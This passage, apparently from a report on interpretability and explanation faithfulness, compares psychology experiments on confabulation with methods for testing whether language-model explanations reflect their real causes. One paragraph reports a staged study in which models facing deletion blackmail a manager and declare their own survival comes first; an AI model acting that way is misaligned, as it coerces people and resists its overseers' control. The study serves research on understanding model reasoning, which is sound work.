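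In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions that seemed unrelated. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenters asked for a detergent. Across eight such words, learning the related pairs raised the average frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Most students could still recall the word pairs, but they said they chose Tide because it was the best-known detergent or because they liked the box.

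Nisbett and Wilson suggested that when people explain how they reached an answer, they judge which causes would plausibly lead to it rather than consult a memory of the process. They base these judgments on theories they share with the rest of their culture. For example, the weave of a stocking seems a better reason for liking it than its place on a table. People will therefore be right whenever the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

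They also retold an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from an image of monkeys swinging from trees. Even when questioned persistently, slightly less than a third of the participants mentioned the moving cord.

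Even that third may not have had accurate insight. Maier also knew of another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, that did not help people find the solution. When he showed it to some participants before the real hint, all of them said that it had helped and that the real hint had played no part.

The strongest evidence came from a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that resembles the case of Clara and Martin. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader was going to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed, from brief descriptions,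 how facts of this type would influence someone.

| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers described the influences on their intelligence ratings very accurately, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. For the other ratings, both groups did badly and made similar mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is no evidence of awareness unless it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison by replacing models' explanations with ones from other models, and found that the models' own explanations had a small advantage.

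Nobody in these experiments looked inside anyone's head. The experimenters could tell that a report was wrong because they had controlled the cause themselves and could compare people who had encountered it with people who had not. The comparison gives an effect on a group, however, and often can't explain one person's answer. The figures for the word pairs show why:

Share of the expected answers due to the cue = (20% − 10%) / 20% = 50%

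This assumes that the cues never steered anyone away from the expected answer. Even then, about half of the students who gave that answer would have given it without the cues, and the experimenters could not tell which students these were, so a student who explained the answer by saying "my mother uses Tide" may have been right.

### Explanations of a single choice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to catch people giving false explanations of their choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26% even when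 the researchers counted everything participants said afterwards. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had. A participant who had picked a blonde woman might be shown the dark-haired one instead and say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the rest. A few participants gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn.

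*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010) reports similar results with jam and tea. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

Choice blindness experiments can prove that one person's explanation of one choice is false, which the stocking experiment could not do. They reveal much less about the true explanation. When a participant chose a blonde woman but cited dark hair as the reason, we know that dark hair didn't attract the participant to her, but we don't know what did.

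Michael Gazzaniga's research on split-brain patients came closer to finding the true cause. Surgeons had treated these patients' epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech, and each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side. In a test from the 1970s, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to the left half of a patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to choose related pictures from a set. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

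The talking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why the left hand chose the shovel. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up explanations for behaviour that began elsewhere in the brain. The experimenters controlled what the patient saw and knew from the anatomy which half of his brain received it, so the test is more conclusive about a single action than the other experiments. It shows that fluent confabulation is possible, but the evidence comes from a handful of people with very unusual brains, so it can't show how common confabulation is in everyone else.

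### How well the experiments have held up

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson had framed their claim so that no evidence could refute it. If people report a cause correctly, Nisbett and Wilson can say that they relied on common sense and happened to be right. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that participants could not observe, because an experimenter detects an effect by comparing groups and each participant belongs to only one.

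They reanalysed the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that the women did have access to their own reasons. The original analysis is fragile. It averaged everyone's reports and correlated those averages with the average effects of only five facts. With five points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so the low figures for sympathy and flexibility cannot rule out moderately good self-knowledge. Adair and Spinner argued in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) that a match between participants and observers is poor evidence that the participants lacked access, because the two groups would also match if both were right.

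Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that position may not have caused the choices of stockings. People may have examined the pairs from left to right, comparing each with the one before. In that case the order of inspection mattered, and those who denied an effect of position were telling the truth. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that shoppers hold off from choosing what they see first. Sher and Winkielman (2014) replied that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general. They may be right, but that evidence doesn't show that position affected these choices. Clara's rowing line raises the same difficulty, because the model may have taken it as a sign of leadership or of wealth.

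The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection gives people access to the process of deciding, and that sceptics have wrongly tested it by asking about the psychological causes of that process. This distinction protects introspection, but it limits what introspective reports can tell someone who asks for reasons. An applicant who wants to know why a recruiter rejected her is asking about causes, and a faithful description of how the recruiter read her file may leave them out.

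Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with 30 students to test whether people could do better with help. After some of the swaps, the interviewer put the card face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student recall the moment of choice. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, how, and what happened next, but never asked "why". Students then noticed the swap in 80% of cases, compared with 33% when they explained their choice in the usual way.

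This is good evidence that people keep more information about their choices than a quick "why?" brings out, but weaker evidence that they can identify their reasons. A student can notice a swap just by remembering which face she picked, even if she is wrong about what attracted her to it. The interviewers also knew which cards the experimenters had swapped. Petitmengin and colleagues checked the transcripts for hints about the faces, but transcripts don't record tone or facial expression.

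More recent work suggests that many participants in choice blindness experiments noticed the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran the task on a computer with 41 people and colour photographs, and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56% of the swaps. When the experimenters later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, they correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had widened at swapped pictures whether or not they said anything. Some had assumed they pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had gone along with the wrong picture and given reasons for choosing it.

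With faces, a second group of 23 people could later identify only 29% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned, so people do sometimes fail to notice or remember a swap. Grassi and colleagues also caution that their results may not fully apply to card tricks done in person. But politeness could matter more in person, since objecting means questioning the experimenter. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* describes three experiments in which participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

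A person who confabulates because they have no idea that the picture changed can look the same to an observer as one who knows and misrepresents their reasons by playing along. Grassi and colleagues could separate the two only with evidence from outside the explanation, such as pupil size. Even pupil size only helped to identify the trials with a swap, and could not predict which swaps people would mention.

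### From people to models

Many of these difficulties arise because nobody can put the same person through the same choice twice. Maier could not make someone forget the moving cord and try the problem again. But an investigator with a model's weights and the original prompt can rerun the model with the same random choices and one line of the prompt removed. The investigator can then check whether a particular answer depended on that line, whereas Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate what share of the "Tide" answers came from the word pairs.

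Copying a model also avoids the problem that an interview can change the person being interviewed. Petitmengin and colleagues' questions may have changed what the students remembered, and participants who notice one swap start looking for others. An investigator can question a thousand copies of a model separately, each starting from the same state, and leave the original run untouched, although the copies may still recognise from the prompt that they are in a test. The investigator can also alter any internal state, while Gazzaniga had to study the few people whose brains surgeons had already divided. Both methods require the model's weights, which most outside investigators don't have.

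On Carruthers's theory, people know their own thoughts better than others do only because they have inner speech and imagery to interpret. If so, much of that advantage would disappear if someone else could read their inner speech. Investigators of models may also benefit from this kind of access. A chain of thought is the nearest thing a model has to inner speech, and an investigator may be allowed to read all of it, though it can leave steps out.

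In other respects, people are much easier to understand than models. Mill could assume that a stranger's body worked like his own, but a model has no body like his. Its words are also weaker evidence, since it can imitate the way people describe their inner lives. Inference to the best explanation doesn't require this resemblance, but investigators draw most of the explanations they think of from experience with people.

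Shared culture also helps observers infer people's reasons. The observers in the job-applicant study knew what affects a judgment of intelligence because they came from the same culture as the readers. Nisbett and Wilson expected observers to do worse with people from another subculture, such as an 18-year-old who likes a party because the band is loud. Training on human text gives a model something like a shared culture with investigators, but they cannot tell in advance how far this extends. For example, GPT-3.5's answers followed the position of the correct option in a list, which few people would give as a reason for believing an answer.

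Like those observers, an investigator who finds "ten years' experience" a convincing reason for choosing Clara is applying a theory about what usually influences hiring. Nisbett and Wilson admitted they were no better than their participants at predicting which influences would matter. Most of the stimuli they expected to work had no effect, and many they expected to do nothing were influential. An investigator who tests only the plausible causes of a model's answer could easily miss the real one.

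## How far can experiments on inputs and outputs go?

Investigators who cannot see a model's weights can still change one thing in a prompt, run the model again and compare the answers. The planted-hint tests do this with a cue the experimenters chose. With an ordinary question, an investigator first has to work out which parts might affect the answer.

### Comparing effects with explanations

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. Across 100 answers, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose candidate A, now the woman, 70% of the time.

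The explanations never cited gender. Most cited skills or personality, and most cited age, which could favor either person. One suggested that the 26-year-old might have more energy, and another that the 54-year-old probably had more life experience.

To find such mismatches systematically, Matton and colleagues use a second model, GPT-4o, to list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages and genders. GPT-4o then rewrites the question several times, changing or removing one concept each time, and the model under test answers each version 50 times. The causal effect (CE) of a concept *C* in a question *x* is:

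CE(*x*, *C*) = average over all edits of *C* of D<sub>KL</sub>( P(answer | edited question) ‖ P(answer | *x*) )

D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if they are identical. To calculate it, one multiplies each probability after the edit by the logarithm of its ratio to the probability before, and adds up the results. For the gender swap:

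0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.69 − 0.27 = 0.42

An edit that moved candidate B only from 74% to 70% would score about 0.004.

The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and edited questions. For gender it is (0% + 0%) / 2 = 0, against a causal effect of 0.42. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two measures across all its concepts:

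F(*x*) = correlation of CE(*x*, *C*) and EE(*x*, *C*)

A score near 1 means that the explanations mostly cite the concepts that matter most, and a negative score means that they tend to cite the ones that matter least. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.27 on a medical exam question about a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The model had to choose a long-term treatment. These are four of the nine concepts:

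| Fact about the patient | Causal effect | Share of explanations citing it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refused fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
| Blood pressure and pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Anorexic | 0.04 | 100% |

When GPT-4o removed the words "alert and oriented", Claude's most frequent answer changed from cognitive-behavioural therapy to in-patient psychiatric care. A doctor reading the explanations would not have known that this detail mattered. The overall score is much less certain, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22.

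The details of a mismatch are often more useful than the score. One question asked whether a rich man or a low-income man was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. But when the edit removed the mentions of wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help with measurements. So the mention of income was part of why it had declined, probably because developers train models to avoid stereotypes.

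Scores also depend on how much a model writes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) reports tests of 75 models in which correlation measures were highly sensitive to wordiness. In those tests, larger models within a family gave more faithful explanations. Matton and colleagues had found GPT-3.5 more faithful than GPT-4o on questions about social bias, but they used only 30 questions, and the uncertainty intervals were wide and overlapped.

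### Resampling a chain of thought

An investigator who can read a model's chain of thought can experiment on that as well. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a chain of thought just before a sentence *S* and had the model continue from there 100 times. Some continuations began with a sentence that meant something different. The researchers compared the final answers in those runs with the answers when *S* stayed in place:

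importance(*S*) = D<sub>KL</sub>( P(answer | *S* replaced by a different idea) ‖ P(answer | *S* kept) )

In one example, a model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was heading for an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is written in binary as 110, without a leading zero. The model's chance of answering correctly fell steadily from sentence 6 to 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first.

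Sentence 13 started a calculation whose result came much later, so an investigator who stopped the model there and made it answer would have missed the sentence's importance. Across 20 chains of thought on hard mathematics problems, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step generally mattered more than sentences that did the arithmetic.

A model may return to an idea after an investigator removes it from its chain of thought, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer returned. In their staged scenario, a model learns that a company is about to wipe it and that the manager responsible is having an affair. Some chains of thought led to blackmail and included declarations that the model's own survival came first. These declarations were the easiest type of sentence to remove, and removing them hardly changed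 the models' decisions (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect.

This is good evidence that the declarations did little to cause the blackmail. It is weaker evidence about self-preservation, since an internal state could have influenced the model even without those sentences, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had almost no effect when inserted into the reasoning. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes eliminated blackmail. An investigator who uses only handwritten edits, for example on the transcript of a real incident, could wrongly conclude that the reasoning made no difference.

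Resampling can also show how a cause works when the model never mentions it. Macar and colleagues took chains of thought that were influenced by a hint but did not mention it, and gave their opening sentences to a model that had not seen the hint. The more sentences the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning".

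They found something similar when Qwen3-8B screened résumés for an IT job. Certain remarks by the model, such as that a candidate was overqualified, made an interview less likely, and which remarks it made varied with the race and gender suggested by the candidate's name. They estimate that these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. If that is right, the stated reasons did affect the decisions, but the explanations were unfaithful because they left out why those reasons came up for one candidate and not another.

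### Using the results to train better explanations

Because these experiments measure what influenced an answer, researchers can also use the results to train models. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training explanations built around the words whose removal most affected a model's prediction. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned influence into a reward. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. Its explanation should then mention "secretly", but only if the word changed the answer:

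reward = 1 if (the explanation mentions the insertion) ⇔ (the insertion changed the answer), otherwise 0

The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a dataset kept out of training. The skill transferred poorly between types of insertion. A Llama model trained on random words such as "secretly" scored only 0.178 on hints about someone's opinion, and a Qwen model showed no such transfer. The explanations also became shorter, which lowers the risk of a false mention but may omit context that a reader needs.

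Cheah and colleagues measured influence only once, before training. Training can change a model's decisions, so its explanations might describe how it used to behave. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to explain its original behaviour while penalising changes in that behaviour. Some changes happened anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for planted hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

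These experiments all used cues chosen in advance. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for causes of odd behaviour in ordinary conversations, at about one to two dollars per investigation. The system found that Gemma-3-27B misread a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min), giving the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The parameter names apparently caused this mistake, which occurred in 26 of 30 runs with the original names but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed them "a" and "b".

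Models trained on thousands of these results became better at predicting how edits would affect their behaviour. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not included. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a different model on the same results, it predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so they found no evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well. Some explanations misled capable readers by making confident, specific predictions that were wrong.

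### Where the experiments fall short

Testing inputs one at a time can miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same output. Suppose Clara's résumé also listed a skiing prize, and either the prize or the rowing line was enough to win her the job. Deleting only one would change nothing, so an investigator who tested each line separately would conclude that neither mattered. Deleting both would give the job to Martin. Testing lines together solves this problem, but a résumé with 20 lines has 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations.

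Something similar may have happened with the 19-year-old patient. Every explanation cited her anorexia, yet removing the word hardly changed the answers. An appendix to *Walk the Talk?* suggests that the model could still infer the eating disorder from her refusal of meals and her belief that she was fat. If so, the explanations may have been right to cite it, and the test may have underestimated its effect. An investigator with access to activations could check whether the model still represented an eating disorder after the edit. With access to the weights, the investigator could try removing that representation directly, whichever words had produced it, although two internal representations can also mask each other's effects.

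An edit can change more than the investigator intended. When Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o change the races of two people in a question, it also changed their genders, so the researchers had to treat race and gender as one concept. Deleting the line about rowing from Clara's résumé also shortens it and removes a sign that she went to university. An investigator with access to the weights can leave the résumé alone and alter one of the model's internal states instead, as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. This avoids accidental changes to the wording, but the state may represent several things.

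Some outputs change after almost any edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose main character changes from Sarah to Anna after a minor change to the prompt. To screen out such accidental changes, they dropped behaviours that had no concrete explanation. They also had a model carry out each edit again from a short description, and about 90% of the results replicated. To limit sampling noise, they counted an edit as effective only if it changed the frequency of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points. Internal access helps only a little. It can remove sampling error by giving exact probabilities for a short answer, but the model would still be sensitive to wording.

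As with the students who answered "Tide", averages may not explain an individual decision. In the nursing example, the model chose candidate B in 74 of 100 runs when B was a woman and in 30 when B was a man. If we imagine pairing each run with a female B with one with a male B, at least 44 of the 74 choices depended on gender, since at most 30 could have stayed the same, and as many as 70 could have depended on it. We can't tell from the percentages which ones did, so a rejected man couldn't use them to prove that he would have been chosen as a woman. An investigator with the weights could settle his case by changing his gender and rerunning the model with the same random numbers. This works best for short answers, because the random numbers no longer line up once the model starts to write different text.

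Finally, models that behave alike may work differently inside. Guo and colleagues compared the model they trained with a penalty to one trained without it. The second model could also explain its original behaviour to some extent. They copied activations from one prompt's run into another's and measured how much this shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and 0.527 in the other. The first model's explanations therefore seem to depend much more on the states that produce its answers, which the accuracy of the explanations alone could not have shown.

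Internal evidence is most valuable when no clean edit exists, for example when investigators want to know whether a model's unspoken belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour. But reading internal states may not be enough. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the target model's behaviour. Access to any of three tools that read the target's activations did not improve Claude's predictions. The tools nearly always detected both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question. But among edits that changed the behaviour, one tool described the feature as causing it in only 0.6% of cases. The researchers did not let Claude alter the activations, because that would have been close to running the experiment.

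## Does finding information inside a model show that the model used it?

Under the working definition, something is a ground of an output only if the model represented it and it affected the output. Tools that read activations test only the first condition. A model that processes Clara's résumé will represent its language, its length, probably her gender and many other things, most of which may not affect the recommendation. So an investigator who can decode "wealthy family" from the activations doesn't yet know whether apparent wealth helped Clara.

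### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents family wealth, they could collect résumés from wealthy and other applicants, run the model on each, and record the activation *h* at one layer. They would then fit a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that this formula gives a high probability for the wealthy applicants and a low one for the others:

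P(wealthy | *h*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

Training the probe doesn't change the model. If the probe also works on new résumés, the information is linearly decodable, meaning a weighted sum of the model's numbers can recover it. A failed probe is weaker evidence, because the model may encode the information in a more complicated way. Probes also find only information that researchers thought to label.

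Even a successful probe may be accurate only because of its own training. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could memorise that "dog" is a noun. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced a check for this, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Researchers give every word a random label and train a second probe to predict those labels. The model can't have learned the random labels, so if the first probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and the second scores 90% on random labels, most of the first probe's accuracy could come from memorisation.

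In 2021, Elazar and colleagues tested whether models use the information that probes find. They located the direction that a probe relied on, removed it from the activations, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property it detected.

A model can use information that probes barely detect, as well as contain information that it doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes both cases in image models that count objects. These models divide a picture into patches and use one extra token to collect the information for the answer. In the middle layers, probes could recover the count only weakly from the patches that contained objects, yet replacing those patches' activations could change the answer. In the final layers, probes read the count accurately from the same patches,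 but replacing their activations had little effect, apparently because the extra token had already collected the information.

Language models can also fail to express information that a probe can read. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asks a model whether one thing causes another, then asks the reverse, and compares the model's yes-or-no answers with a probe's readings of its activations from the same run. The probe could pick up the direction of causation even where the answers did not express it. An investigator who saw only the probe's result would credit the model with an answer it didn't give.

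### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a small selection of features, drawn from a dictionary of thousands or more. In its basic form:

- *f* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub> *h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)
- *ĥ* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>
- loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*f*‖<sub>1</sub>

The first line calculates how strongly each feature is active, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line adds the active features together to produce *ĥ*, an approximation of the original activation. Training reduces the loss, which combines the approximation error with an L1 penalty that rises with the total strength of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse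 Autoencoders* that the penalty also has undesirable side effects, and they designed a variant of the autoencoder to reduce them.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. If a feature responds to rowing clubs, private schools and ski holidays, they might call it "wealthy family". If Clara's résumé activates it, they can infer that the résumé resembles those texts in some way that the model represents. But the name is a guess, and the dictionary of features may leave out the one that affected the model's output.

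A sparse autoencoder may miss most of the features a model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features a model uses.

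Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed in practical tests. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Simple linear probes did better and needed little compute, and the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried them on a wider range of probing tasks. Simpler methods achieved similar results even in identifying misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, where the autoencoders had seemed promising. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that work, suggests that developers had been improving the wrong thing, since better reconstructions did not make the autoencoders more useful.

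These results count most heavily against using sparse autoencoders to detect something that researchers can already label. An investigator who doesn't know why Clara won has no labels to train a probe with, and may still want a list of possible reasons from a sparse autoencoder. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out uses of this kind.

### Changing the state

Interventions test the second condition for a ground, that it made a difference. There are three common types:

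- **Activation patching** replaces a state in one run with the corresponding state from another run, for example one without the rowing line.
- **Ablation** removes a state, by setting it to zero or to some neutral value, as Karvonen and Marks did with race and gender.
- **Steering** adds a chosen direction to the activations. Lindsey's concept injection is an example.

If *s* is a state in the original run and *s*′ is its replacement, the effect of the patch on an answer is:

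effect = P(answer | prompt) − P(answer | prompt, do(*s* = *s*′))

The "do" means that the investigator forces the state to take this value, whatever the prompt would normally have produced.

Suppose the model chooses Clara with a probability of 0.80 when her résumé includes the rowing line and 0.35 when it doesn't, so the line raises the probability by 0.45. Probes on the run with the line detect both "has led a team" and "wealthy family". The investigator replaces the leadership component of the activations with its value from the run without the line, and the probability falls to 0.78. Replacing only the wealth component lowers it to 0.50.

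| Component replaced | P(Clara) | Effect | Share of the line's total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | – | – |
| Leadership | 0.78 | 0.02 | 4% |
| Wealth | 0.50 | 0.30 | 67% |

In this invented case, the model represented both considerations, but wealth accounted for nearly all of the measurable effect. The remaining 0.13 might come from other information in the line or from the two components acting together.

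Steering provides weaker evidence about what caused a particular answer. If adding a "wealthy family" direction makes the model choose Martin, this shows that the direction can influence hiring decisions, but not that it influenced the original choice of Clara. Patching and ablation test the original choice more directly, though they can also mislead, for instance when another part of the network compensates for the missing state. Mislabeling is a problem for these methods too. If the "wealth" direction actually represents a region of the country, an investigator could measure its effect correctly and still wrongly conclude that the model used wealth.

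### A lens that turns activations into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a new way to read activations together with an unusually large set of interventions to test the readings. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call the method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It improves on the logit lens, which takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it into words as if it came from the last layer. The logit lens works poorly in earlier layers because the network encodes information differently there. The J-lens calculates a correction for each layer ℓ:

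- *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ, *t*</sub>
- lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> *h*))

The expression in the first line is a Jacobian, which measures how much each number in the final layer would change if each number in the activation at layer ℓ changed slightly. *t* is the position of a token, *t*′ is the same position or a later one, and the average covers 1,000 prompts. In the second line, "norm" rescales the result, *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix the model uses to score next tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, immediately or later.

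A high-ranking word means that the activation contains something that makes the model more likely to say that word *on average across many contexts*. A probe can't show this, because it is based on correlations with labels, while the lens is based on effects on the output. But a high rank doesn't show what the activation did in a particular prompt. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the readings mix concepts with predictions of the next few tokens, so a word may appear on the list only because the model is about to write it.

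The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words. It also doesn't show how concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to several thoughts. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers the readings are mostly unintelligible, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing of this type.

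### Swapping concepts inside Claude

Each word has its own direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the set of activations that they can build by adding together a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of its variance. To find out what that small part does, they exchanged one concept for another:

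- *c* = *V*<sup>+</sup>*h*
- *h*′ = *h* + *V*(swap(*c*) − *c*)

*V* contains the directions for the two words, and its pseudoinverse, *V*<sup>+</sup>, measures how much of each direction is present in the activation. The formula swaps those two amounts and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on Haiku 4.5.

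On Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model used the intermediate concept to compute the answer. If the "spider" direction instead contained some of the direction for "8", swapping it could change the answer without affecting any reasoning, but both kinds of swap should then work at the same depth.

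The same paper has one of the clearest examples of information that is present but unused. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 different tasks involving a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". The lens showed "Spanish" in every task.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
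| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. Someone who read "Spanish" in the activations and concluded that this was why the model continued in Spanish would have had a plausible explanation but identified the wrong internal state. The model must also have represented the language in another form that the lens didn't show.

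Information can also affect an output without appearing in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

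Asking the model about line length led it to put the count into a form it could report, but the line break had depended on the count in some other form. So when a model correctly reports a ground for its output, the report may rely on a different internal state from the one that produced the output.

### Which contents can a model report?

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a model can report what is in its J-space and reason flexibly with it, while much of its other processing runs automatically. To test the claim about reports, they built directions for various concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance.

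The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the part of the concept's representation inside the J-space brought the substitute into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder at equal strength. That 5% fell to zero when they held the concept's J-space values fixed, so even the remainder's small effect seems to have passed through the J-space.

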